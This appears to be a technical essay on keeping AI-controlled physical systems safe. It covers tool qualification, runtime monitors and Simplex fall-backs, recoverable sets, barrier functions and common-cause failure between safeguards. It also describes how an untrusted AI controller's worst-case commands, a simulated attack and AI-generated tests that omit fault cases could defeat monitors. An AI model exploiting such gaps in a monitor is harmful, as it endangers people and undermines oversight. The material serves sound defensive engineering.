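A verified program relies on other software besides the kernel. Ten AI agents built a file-compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing its output always restores the original data. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, about 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. This is strong evidence that such proofs work for the parts of a program they cover.

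No checker can verify that the equations describe the real plant. Cook examined formally verified collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft do not do. In the reactor example, deposits in the cooling pipes might halve the cooling term, changing the equation to dx/dt = −0.5x + x³. Deviations would then die out only below about 7 degrees. A deviation of 8 degrees would make the reactor run away, even though the proof for the old equation would still be valid.

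### Tool qualification

Long before AI, engineers had to decide how far to trust their tools. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can introduce a fault into a correct program. Tool qualification provides evidence that a tool is trustworthy enough for its particular use.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, uses two questions to decide whether a software tool needs qualification. The first, which itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* calls "error injection", is whether an error in the tool could put a safety-relevant fault into the product or keep people from finding one already there. The second is how likely another step is to prevent or detect the tool's error. Siemens explains that the two answers determine a tool confidence level (TCL), and that only tools at TCL1 need no further qualification. Semiconductor Engineering's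 *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that most tools can introduce or miss errors, so the level usually depends on the other steps.

| Can the tool introduce or hide a fault? | Confidence that another step catches the error | Level | Further qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 | Yes |

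These rules favour using AI to write proofs. A wrong proof could hide a fault, but the kernel would almost certainly reject it. Engineers therefore need to qualify the kernel rather than the AI, provided people have reviewed the specification.

An AI that generates tests can also be fairly safe to use. For the programmable trip, it might produce 5,000 sequences of pressure readings, and a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the right output for each. The AI cannot put a fault into the trip this way, but it can hide one by leaving out the sequence that would reveal it. Such an omission does no harm if engineers still run every test they would have run without the AI. If the AI's tests replace theirs, some other step has to reveal the gaps. A conventional tool can list the lines of code that no test has run, but even tests that run every line may not include every dangerous sequence.

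Drafting requirements carries more risk, because later steps may build on a mistake. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by language models with ones written by human experts. The texts closely resembled each other, but the models tended to settle requirements too early, give unsupported estimates and specify too much. For example, an AI might write that the trip must close the feed within five seconds when nobody has calculated how fast the pressure rises. Programmers would then build a five-second trip, testers would confirm that it meets the limit, and a proof could establish that it does so for every input. An engineer can catch the error by checking the draft against the hazard study and the reaction data, but may not think to do so if the draft reads like an expert's work.

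Letting an AI alone declare a test passed is the hardest of these uses to justify. If it wrongly passes a trip that failed, it hides a fault that, by assumption, no later step will detect, so the tool is classed as TCL3. Like any AI assessor, it would need to be tested on many cases with known results to be qualified. An AI is also unnecessary for the trip test, because ordinary code can compare the closing time with the limit. The AI could still review the passed tests and send any odd ones to an engineer.

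In the chip industry, Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight EDA takes a similar view. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, Velegalati recommends that engineers treat AI tools as development tools, qualify them, and make sure others can reproduce and audit their outputs. Velegalati also wants people to give the final sign-off, which helps only if they can check the output. *Culture Clashes* (2026) accounts for this by classifying uses of language models in safety engineering according to how observable the output is, how autonomous the model is, and the impact of an error.

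### REACT and SemaLens

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu's *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes using AI throughout verification, from plain-English requirements to monitoring. The three work for the company KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center and describe their work as a "research idea paper". One proposed component, REACT, would help people write and test requirements, and the other, SemaLens, would help them analyse neural networks that interpret camera images.

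In the example given for REACT, an experimental NASA rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model first rewrites this requirement in restricted English, whose grammar allows only one meaning per sentence. Since the original may be ambiguous, the model often produces several versions. Formal tools find how these differ and turn the differences into scenarios, which the user accepts or rejects until one version remains. REACT then translates that version into a logical formula, checks for conflicts with other requirements and generates test cases.

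Mavridou and colleagues regard the user's choice as critical because the AI may misunderstand details of the field. The choice is a check that does not depend on AI, but it works less well when every version contains the same mistake, because comparing the versions then doesn't reveal it. If all the versions of the trip's requirement assumed a working pressure sensor, none of the scenarios would contain a broken one.

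SemaLens uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. One of these, CLIP, scores how well an image matches a caption. In the rover example, SemaLens counts "the rover has reached the cone" as true if the score is above 0.4. A conventional program then applies the logical formula to the sequence of true and false values. If CLIP mistakes an orange jacket for the cone, the program will wrongly conclude that the rover has met its requirement, even though it applied the formula correctly.

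| Output | What produces it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in restricted English | Language model | Yes: the user, with scenarios from formal tools |
| Logical formula and conflict analysis | Formal tools | Rests on formal rules rather than AI judgment |
| Test cases | Generated from the formal requirements | Traceable to each requirement |
| Verdict on an image sequence | CLIP scores, then a conventional program | Only the logic, not the scores |
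| Generated test images | Image-generating model | None described |
| Measure of what a set of images covers | Vision-language model scores | None described |
| Explanation of why a network chose a label | Comparison with CLIP's internal representations | None described |

The outputs that nothing else checks can still help find faults. SemaLens could search thousands of hours of video for unusual scenes, and people could watch the ones it selected. Mavridou and colleagues also suggest running it on the vehicle as a monitor, where nobody would have time to review its scores before something acted on them.

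In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using foundation models only as constrained assistants, with independent checks wherever people can formally specify a correct result. People could write such specifications for most of REACT, but a traffic cone, like a pedestrian, has no formal definition. The rover's engineers would instead have to measure how often CLIP is wrong on labelled images from the places where the rover will drive.

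## Designing the monitor, the switch and the fall-back

The rover's engineers can measure how often CLIP mistakes an orange jacket for a traffic cone, but they also have to decide what will keep the rover safe when it does. The reactor's designers had an easy answer, which was to close the feed. A vehicle keeps rolling after its motor stops, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so their designers have more to work out. They go through four steps:

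1. Choose a safe state for each hazard.
2. Build a fall-back controller that can bring the system to that state.
3. Work out from which conditions the fall-back can still do so.
4. Make the monitor switch to the fall-back before the system leaves those conditions.

Each step depends on the one before. A team that starts with the monitor may build one that detects every dangerous situation, but too late for any fall-back to help.

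### Choosing a safe state and a fall-back

Designers have to check a proposed safe state against the whole list of hazards. A car that has stopped on a motorway cannot run into a wall, but another car can run into it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could steer to the side of the road and then stop, and that a drone could fly to the closest emergency landing place.

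The safe state largely determines which kind of fall-back will do:

| Fall-back | Example | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The trip closes the reactor's feed | A state that stays safe without further control | Some systems cannot stop safely |
| Degraded operation | A robot slows down near a wall | A limit that is safe whatever the AI does within it | The AI component stays in control |
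| Simpler controller | The plant's old controller takes over | Evidence that it can recover from the point of takeover | Lower performance |
| Handover to a person | A pilot takes the controls | Time, attention and working controls | The person may be slow or incapacitated |

Stopping is usually the easiest fall-back to justify, because little has to keep working afterwards. A simpler controller suits a system that has to keep running.

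Handover works only if the person has enough time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard for uncrewed aircraft better known as F3269, accepts a person as the fall-back, but a near-accident in May 2016 shows how little time that person may have. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice warned the pilot, and the instructor radioed three orders to recover. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, 900 feet a second, the aircraft would have hit the ground within four more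 seconds.

In this case, the pilot was the untrusted controller and the automatic system was the protection layer. A reactor operator may have much longer to act, although the company with the stripping column counted an alarm only if the operator had 30 minutes to respond.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

The F-16's recovery ended in a climb, which is safe only for a while because somebody still has to land the aircraft. Designers look for a state that the aircraft can hold while people decide what to do next. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not cross. The aircraft can circle only until fuel runs low, so the designers also need a plan for landing. The fall-back has to start while there is enough fuel to complete it.

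Ending the flight is sometimes the least bad fall-back. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a German study of cargo delivery by uncrewed aircraft over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses the edge of its permitted area, the protection layer ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area. A crash can count as a safe state here only because the aircraft carries no passengers and the hazard is harm to people on the ground.

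An aircraft may have several fall-backs, and the best one depends on what has failed. ASTM requires the monitor to have a priority scheme for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the least risky outcome. In another design that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a conventional controller takes over from a learning autopilot, and the pilot can take over from both by disengaging the autopilot or moving the yoke.

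### The Simplex architecture and the F3269 pattern

The basic arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, has a monitor that chooses between an untrusted controller and a simple fall-back. Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and others presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system while it was running. If the new controller misbehaved, the old one took over. In 2001 Sha described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it "run time assurance" in 2013, and ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. The idea has since spread to newer kinds of AI. Zheng and colleagues, for example, put a Simplex layer beneath controllers that use foundation models.

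F3269 calls the untrusted part the "complex function". This can be an AI component, or ordinary software that nobody developed to aviation standards. Four trusted parts surround it:

- An input manager checks the data from the sensors. It marks a compass reading outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid, for example, and compares readings with what the aircraft's motion makes possible.
- A safety monitor decides which controller should be in charge.
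- A switch obeys only the monitor and passes on the commands of exactly one controller at a time.
- One or more recovery functions serve as fall-backs.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that these parts need the same level of assurance that the AI component would have needed without them. The pattern therefore requires just as much proof, but for parts that are small and conventional enough for engineers to provide it.

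The standard sets two limits. If the system crosses the trigger threshold, the fall-back takes over. If it then crosses the predefined bounds, the protection has failed. The fall-back may bring the system back across the threshold or keep it safely between the two limits for the rest of the flight.

Designers also have to state where the protection works. F3269 defines its coverage as

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

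Each F is the set of operating conditions in which one fall-back works, and each M is the set in which one monitor works. The system may operate only in conditions where at least one fall-back and at least one monitor work. If engineers have shown that a vehicle's emergency braking works on dry roads only, wet roads are outside the coverage even if the monitor works in rain. Nagarajan and colleagues add a condition missing from the formula, that the monitor must trigger a fall-back that suits the situation. A monitor that detects ice but can only order hard braking doesn't protect the vehicle, even though it satisfies the formula if some other fall-back works on ice.

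The US aviation regulator's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024) lists three research questions about runtime assurance: whether the monitor's evaluation model has been built correctly, how confident anyone can be in the fall-back, and why the fall-back isn't the main controller if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer to the last question is that the fall-back is safe but does the job less well. For example, a car that brakes whenever anything comes near it is safe in many situations but useless as transport. If the fall-back did the whole job as well as the AI component, the owners wouldn't need the AI.

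### Which states are recoverable

Let x be the state of the system, such as a vehicle's speed and its distance from an obstacle. Let A be the set of allowed states, in which no accident has happened. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the fall-back can still prevent one:

R = { x₀ : if the fall-back takes over at x₀, the state stays in A from then on and reaches the safe state }

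R is smaller than A. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so its state is allowed, but no brakes can stop it in time.

The recoverable set depends on the fall-back. Under the AI controller, the reactor's temperature deviation x, in tens of degrees, followed dx/dt = −x + x³, and the reaction ran away above 10 degrees. A fall-back that doubled the cooling would change the equation to dx/dt = −2x + x³ and could recover from any deviation below about 14 degrees. If that fall-back relies on a second cooling pump and the pump is broken, the recoverable set shrinks, and the monitor has to use the smaller set.

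The switching rule follows from the definition. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states it in the form that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* calls a Simplex filter:

command sent = the AI's command, if the predicted next state is in R; otherwise the fall-back's command

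Suppose the system starts in R, the set of recoverable states, from which the fall-back can keep it safe. The monitor lets a command through only if the next state will also be in R, and otherwise uses the fall-back. The system therefore stays recoverable at every step, however bad the AI's commands are.

This argument depends on the prediction being right. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the monitor's own equations. They then used a more detailed simulator, which included effects that the equations left out, to find how far ahead the monitor had to predict. Experiments on the real robot gave a result close to the simulator's.

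### A braking example

A vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fall-back can brake at 5 m/s². It takes 0.4 seconds from the moment the danger arises until the brakes act, and the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre. Without any acceleration in the meantime, the vehicle needs:

- 10 × 0.4 = 4 m before the brakes act;
- 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop;
- 1 m for the sensor error.

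The monitor therefore has to switch when the sensor shows 15 m.

This assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed during the 0.4 seconds. But the AI component is still in control then, and it might accelerate. If v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration the AI can command, b the braking rate and e the sensor error, the switching distance is

D = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) + e

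With a = 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 4.16 m before the brakes act and reaches 10.8 m/s. It then needs 11.66 m to stop, so the switching distance is about 16.8 m.

The extra 1.8 m matters because if the monitor waits until the sensor reads 15 m and the obstacle is really 14 m away, the vehicle hits it at about 4.3 m/s. The monitor must therefore allow for the worst command the AI component can give, not just the worst one seen in testing. A component that has never accelerated towards an obstacle may still do so in an untested situation, and only the motor or a trusted limiter sets a firm bound on acceleration.

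The other quantities need the same caution. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the distance rises from 16.8 to 28.5 m. If the obstacle is a cyclist approaching at 2 m/s, the vehicle needs another 5 m on a dry road, because the cyclist keeps moving during the 2.6 seconds or so that the vehicle takes to stop.

### Checking commands and checking states

The monitor in this example watches only the vehicle's speed and position. It needs no information from the AI component, but it has to allow for any command the AI might give. Winther and Fredriksen point out that checking the state also leaves the AI the most freedom, because the monitor can wait until the last moment to intervene if the state changes slowly enough.

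A monitor can also check each command before it reaches the motor. If it blocks every command to accelerate within 25 m of an obstacle, the vehicle can no longer speed up by the time it reaches the switching point, so 15 m is enough again. However, somebody has to write the rules, and Winther and Fredriksen note that the monitor will reject any command that breaks them, even one that is better than a conventional controller's.

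Checking commands alone is not enough. The vehicle can gain speed on a steep hill even when every command is within its limits, and a series of reasonable-looking valve settings can raise the reactor's pressure. F3269 lets designers check commands, states or both. Checking both is often best, because limiting commands makes the worst case less severe and checking the state can catch what the limit misses.

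### Barrier functions

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely, which can mean that a vehicle goes from normal driving to full braking at once. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a formula h that assigns each state a number, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may choose any command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designers choose. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so it may not fall at all and the system cannot leave the set.

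For the vehicle, h can be the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance from the obstacle. (To keep the example short, this ignores reaction time and sensor error.) If the vehicle accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance from the obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
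|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

This kind of filter changes the AI's command only as much as the limit requires. At 30 m it doesn't interfere with an AI component that can accelerate at 2 m/s², and at 15 m it turns a command to keep going into moderate braking.

Jäger and colleagues nevertheless chose Simplex for their robot because of three problems with the filter. In a complicated system, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and the computer may find no solution or find one too late. Finding a suitable h is also hard when the brakes or motors have limited power. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter can turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery.

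They also considered blending, in which the vehicle follows a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and the fall-back's share increases as the danger grows. The vehicle moves smoothly, but the commands can cancel each other out. If the AI component steers left around a tree and the fall-back steers right, the average leads straight into the tree.

The robot's Simplex monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. It kept the robot safe under deliberately injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving.

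### Two working systems

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex protection for two machines with neural-network controllers. In both, the network and the trusted parts ran in separate virtual machines on one chip, so their independence depended on the software that separated them.

One machine was a rotary pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and has to balance a rod upright at the end of it. Stopping the motor would let the rod fall, so the fall-back was a simple controller that computes the motor's voltage from four quantities, the two angles and their rates of change. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid:

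xᵀPx < 1

Here x lists the four quantities and P is a table of weights. The left-hand side acts as an index of instability, which is 0 when the rod is upright and still. The monitor switches to the fall-back when the index reaches 1.

When somebody pushed the rod hard, the monitor switched to the fall-back, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. Sending the state to the network and getting its command back took up to 3.976 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, just under the control period of 4 milliseconds. A command could realistically arrive late, so the monitor also checks that new commands keep arriving.

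The monitor checked only the current state, not the predicted one, so Nesti and colleagues accept that a single bad command could push the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state beyond recovery. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the real recoverable set. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated starts from the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fall-back failed. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a layer that protects people would need either the prediction or a proven margin.

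The other machine was a small wheeled rover in a corridor about 2 metres wide. Its monitor measured the distance ahead and to both sides with lidar, a laser range finder, and did not use the camera. As the rover approached an obstacle, it passed through three zones. The fall-back limited its speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and stopped it in the innermost.

Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall with a constant command close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle (100 milliseconds). They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and entered the outer zones, where the fall-back limited its speed. It reached the end of the corridor without having to stop.

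The side zones are less well justified. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. They argued that this was safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But the simulated attack exceeded that limit, and they report no test of the side zones at 3 m/s. By the rule from the braking example, the side zones should allow for the rover's top speed unless a trusted part enforces a lower one.

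### A fall-back that nobody has verified

It may be hard to build a fall-back for a complicated system that engineers can prove safe. Black-Box Simplex, a design by Mehmood and colleagues, removes the need for that proof, so even the fall-back can be a neural network. As with AI-written proofs, the system relies on a checker rather than on whatever produced the plan.

In each control cycle, the AI component proposes one command. The fall-back adds later commands to make a complete plan, ending in a state that stays safe indefinitely. A conventional program simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the program stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the system continues with the plan it stored earlier.

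Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. A new plan can replace the stored one only after passing the check, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. The non-AI protection layer here consists of the checker, the stored plan and the switch.

The tests used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The fall-back used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance table of hundreds of gigabytes. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the checker added, the closest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

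A margin of half a foot is enough only if the checker's model of the aircraft is exact. Wind and sensor errors would use it up, so the designers would have to include them in the check. Mehmood and colleagues did this for a simulation of seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and the check took only about 2 milliseconds. Checking aircraft takes more computing. Their laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose a new command every two seconds. In this design, running out of time takes control away from the AI component but is not dangerous.

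### Late switching and needless trips

A monitor that switches too late may allow an accident, while one that switches too early interrupts a system that was in no danger. Designers cannot avoid both errors just by moving the threshold. If the vehicle always used the wet-road distance of 28.5 m, it would brake on dry city streets for many obstacles it could easily have avoided.

A better estimate of the recoverable set reduces needless switching without making the system less safe. Engineers choose a set that is certainly too small, because one that is too large is dangerous. The needless switching happens in the recoverable states that this set leaves out. Jäger and colleagues leave out fewer states by calculating separate sets for different curvatures of the path. On a given stretch, the robot treats a state as recoverable if it lies in all the sets that apply there. They also give the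 robot several fall-backs with different settings, since one may recover where another cannot. The vehicle could do the same with wet and dry roads, but would then need a reliable way to tell which it was on.

Checking the actual situation also helps. In a simulation with four F-16s, the aircraft stayed at least 5,342 feet apart under the neural networks alone, but came within 1,600 feet of each other under Black-Box Simplex. Both met the 1,500-foot safety rule, and the aircraft kept much closer to their intended routes under Black-Box Simplex. Another approach, Neural Simplex, passes some information from the fall-back to the AI component to reduce switching. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends such cooperation to perception, where the safeguard may have to recognise objects.

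F3269 tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms in the specification. It also warns them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed AI component. Such a component would need the fall-back more often, and the fall-back could fail each time.

### Returning control to the AI component

If the monitor returned control to the AI component as soon as the system was back inside the recoverable set, the AI component could immediately push it out again, and the two controllers might alternate many times a second. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between controllers can make the system unstable even if each is stable by itself.

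The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away. The pendulum's monitor switches to the fall-back when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it has dropped below 0.1, a value Nesti and colleagues chose by experiment. Designers can also require the fall-back to stay in control for a minimum time. For an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, F3269 describes giving control back to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

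These rules work well when the cause was temporary, such as a push or a gust of wind, but they don't help if the AI component is at fault, because it will probably repeat its mistake. A vehicle that has just braked for a box would accelerate towards it again, and each attempt would be a new demand on the fall-back.

The rover lifts the speed limits automatically when it moves away from the wall, but after a full stop, a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. On a vehicle without an operator nearby, the monitor could count the switches and lock the AI component out after, say, three in an hour. The fall-back would then have to be able to finish the journey or wait safely for help.

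## Making the layer independent of the AI

The rover's monitor contains no AI, but it runs on the same chip as the neural network it monitors. If the chip overheats, the rover loses its controller and its safeguard at once. Building a layer without AI removes only one thing it could share with the AI component. The two may still share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance crew, or their designs may rest on the same mistaken assumption about the plant.

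### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose two protection channels can each shut down the reactor, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then

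chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 to the pair's failure probability, and coincidences contribute less than 0.000001. The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | once in 1,000,000 demands |
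| 1% | once in about 91,000 |
| 10% | once in about 10,000 |
| All | once in 1,000 |

Adding channels with the same weakness hardly helps. Even with a third, the reactor would be unprotected about once in 10,000 demands, whereas halving β would halve the failures.

The AI component and the trip can fail from a shared cause in the same way. Suppose the AI component starts 0.2 overpressures a year and the trip fails on one demand in 200. If these failures were independent, 0.001 overpressures a year would get through. But perhaps one overpressure in ten happens because dirt has blocked the thin pipe to the AI component's pressure sensor, and the trip's switch is on the same pipe. The trip then fails every time the blockage is the cause, so 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.005 = 0.0209 overpressures a year get through. The trip's actual risk reduction factor is just under 10, not 200. A better trip on the same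 pipe could not raise the factor above 10, because the blockage would still disable it in one overpressure in ten.

For hardware, engineers can estimate β from failure records, but joint failures are rare, so most projects use a scoring table instead. The table in Part 6 of IEC 61508 gives points for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies, and maintenance by different people at different times. The total gives a β between 0.5% and 10%, so the 10% in the example is at the cautious end of the range. The points are based largely on engineering judgement, and the method covers only hardware.

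Software has no comparable table. Two copies of one program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs, so their β for software faults is 100%. For two different programs that do the same job, somebody has to measure how often they fail together.

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system compares the results. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used two programs and disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs gave different results. Comparing results detects a mistake in one program, but not a mistake that both contain.

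Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

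Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

One mistake that students shared was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

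Their counts also show why nobody can look up a β for software. The average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, and the average pair failed together about 13 times. That is a β of roughly 2%, which would make a second program well worth having. But some pairs never failed together, while one program failed 71 times and a program from the other university failed on all 71 of those inputs. A buyer cannot tell in advance which kind of pair two programs will be.

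The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many agents calculated the circle through three points, when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Even programs in different languages often failed on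 exactly the same inputs, which fits the evidence that AI models share errors.

Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because two of their members made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

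Independence matters even if the protection layer uses no AI when it runs. If a coding agent writes the trip's program and a similar agent writes the limits on the AI component's commands, both safeguards may contain the same mistake.

### The case against multiplying

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to assume that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. Nobody can feasibly show that the failures are independent. By the 3/T rule, testing the pair directly would take 300 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace that test.

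Bloomfield and Rushby also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for any system. In a San Francisco accident they cite, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian beneath a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the person several yards. Two perception systems from different makers might both fail here, since neither is likely to have seen anything like it in training. Such cases also don't seem to run out as developers collect more of them.

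They do want different systems to back each other up, but without a safety claim that depends on multiplying the systems' failure probabilities. Nuclear power stations usually have a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the safety target. The limitation system almost certainly makes shutdowns rarer, which is valuable because they are disruptive and expensive. Nobody has to calculate exactly how independent it is of the other systems.

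Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than assuming the parts are independent. This is practical for a layer as simple as the reactor's trip, because an engineer can check what else depends on each part.

### From the sensor to the design assumptions

**Sensor.** A second pressure sensor helps little if it is on the same pipe as the first. The trip needs its own connection to the vessel, which means another opening in the steel and another instrument to calibrate. Sharing readings can still be useful, because comparing two sensors can show that one is faulty. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* recommends wiring any shared sensor to the safety system, which then passes the reading to the control system. At the reactor, the AI component could receive the trip's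 reading this way, but the trip would never depend on data from the AI component.

The trip should have its own relay or processor. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies count a trip with two sensors, one processor and two valves as two trips, each with one sensor and one valve. This improves the calculated result, but one fault in the processor still disables the whole trip. Two processors from the same manufacturer can also contain the same bug, so the strictest engineers want processors from different manufacturers, programmed by different people. This requires extra training and spare parts.

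The AI component moves its feed valve all day, and the valve may eventually stick open. If the trip relies on that same valve, the fault that causes the overpressure also stops the trip from ending it. A separate shut-off valve solves this, but staff have to test it, and a full test usually interrupts production.

The reactor's trip closes the feed when it loses current, so it can safely share a power supply with the AI component. An emergency cooling pump needs power to run, so it needs its own generator or battery.

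**Network.** A fault or an intruder on a shared network can reach both the AI control system and the protection layer. Separate networks prevent this, but operators then lose the single display that shows them the whole process. Integration also makes it harder to prove that the parts are independent. *Demonstrating Separation and Independence of Automated Systems* (2015) warns that in modern plants perhaps only automation specialists can prove it.

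**Software updates.** If a technician installs the same faulty update on the controller and the trip on the same night, both can fail the next morning. Updating them weeks apart has almost no downside, except that one system keeps its known bugs for longer.

**Maintenance staff.** A technician can miscalibrate every pressure sensor in the plant by using a faulty gauge, or forget to remove a bypass, a temporary connection that disables the trip during maintenance. Bridges and colleagues criticize the usual SIL calculation for counting only instrument failures. They say that including such human errors can turn a SIL 3 function into a SIL 1 function. They also refuse to count the same work crew twice in one accident scenario, a rule that may require paying a second technician.

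**Design assumptions.** Control Engineering describes a tank with two level sensors that use different technologies and were calibrated by different people. If the company replaces the tank with a smaller one and nobody adjusts the sensors, both will give wrong readings. The reactor has a similar weakness if the simulator that trained the AI component and the trip's 10 bar limit were both based on the same calculation of how fast the reaction heats up. With a faster-reacting raw material, both the AI component and the trip would respond too late. Only a separate calculation, preferably with a laboratory test, protects against this.

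### Ways of separating the parts

| Method | Protects against | What remains shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computers | Faults in the AI component's computer and software | Building, staff, assumptions | Space, weight, power and wiring |
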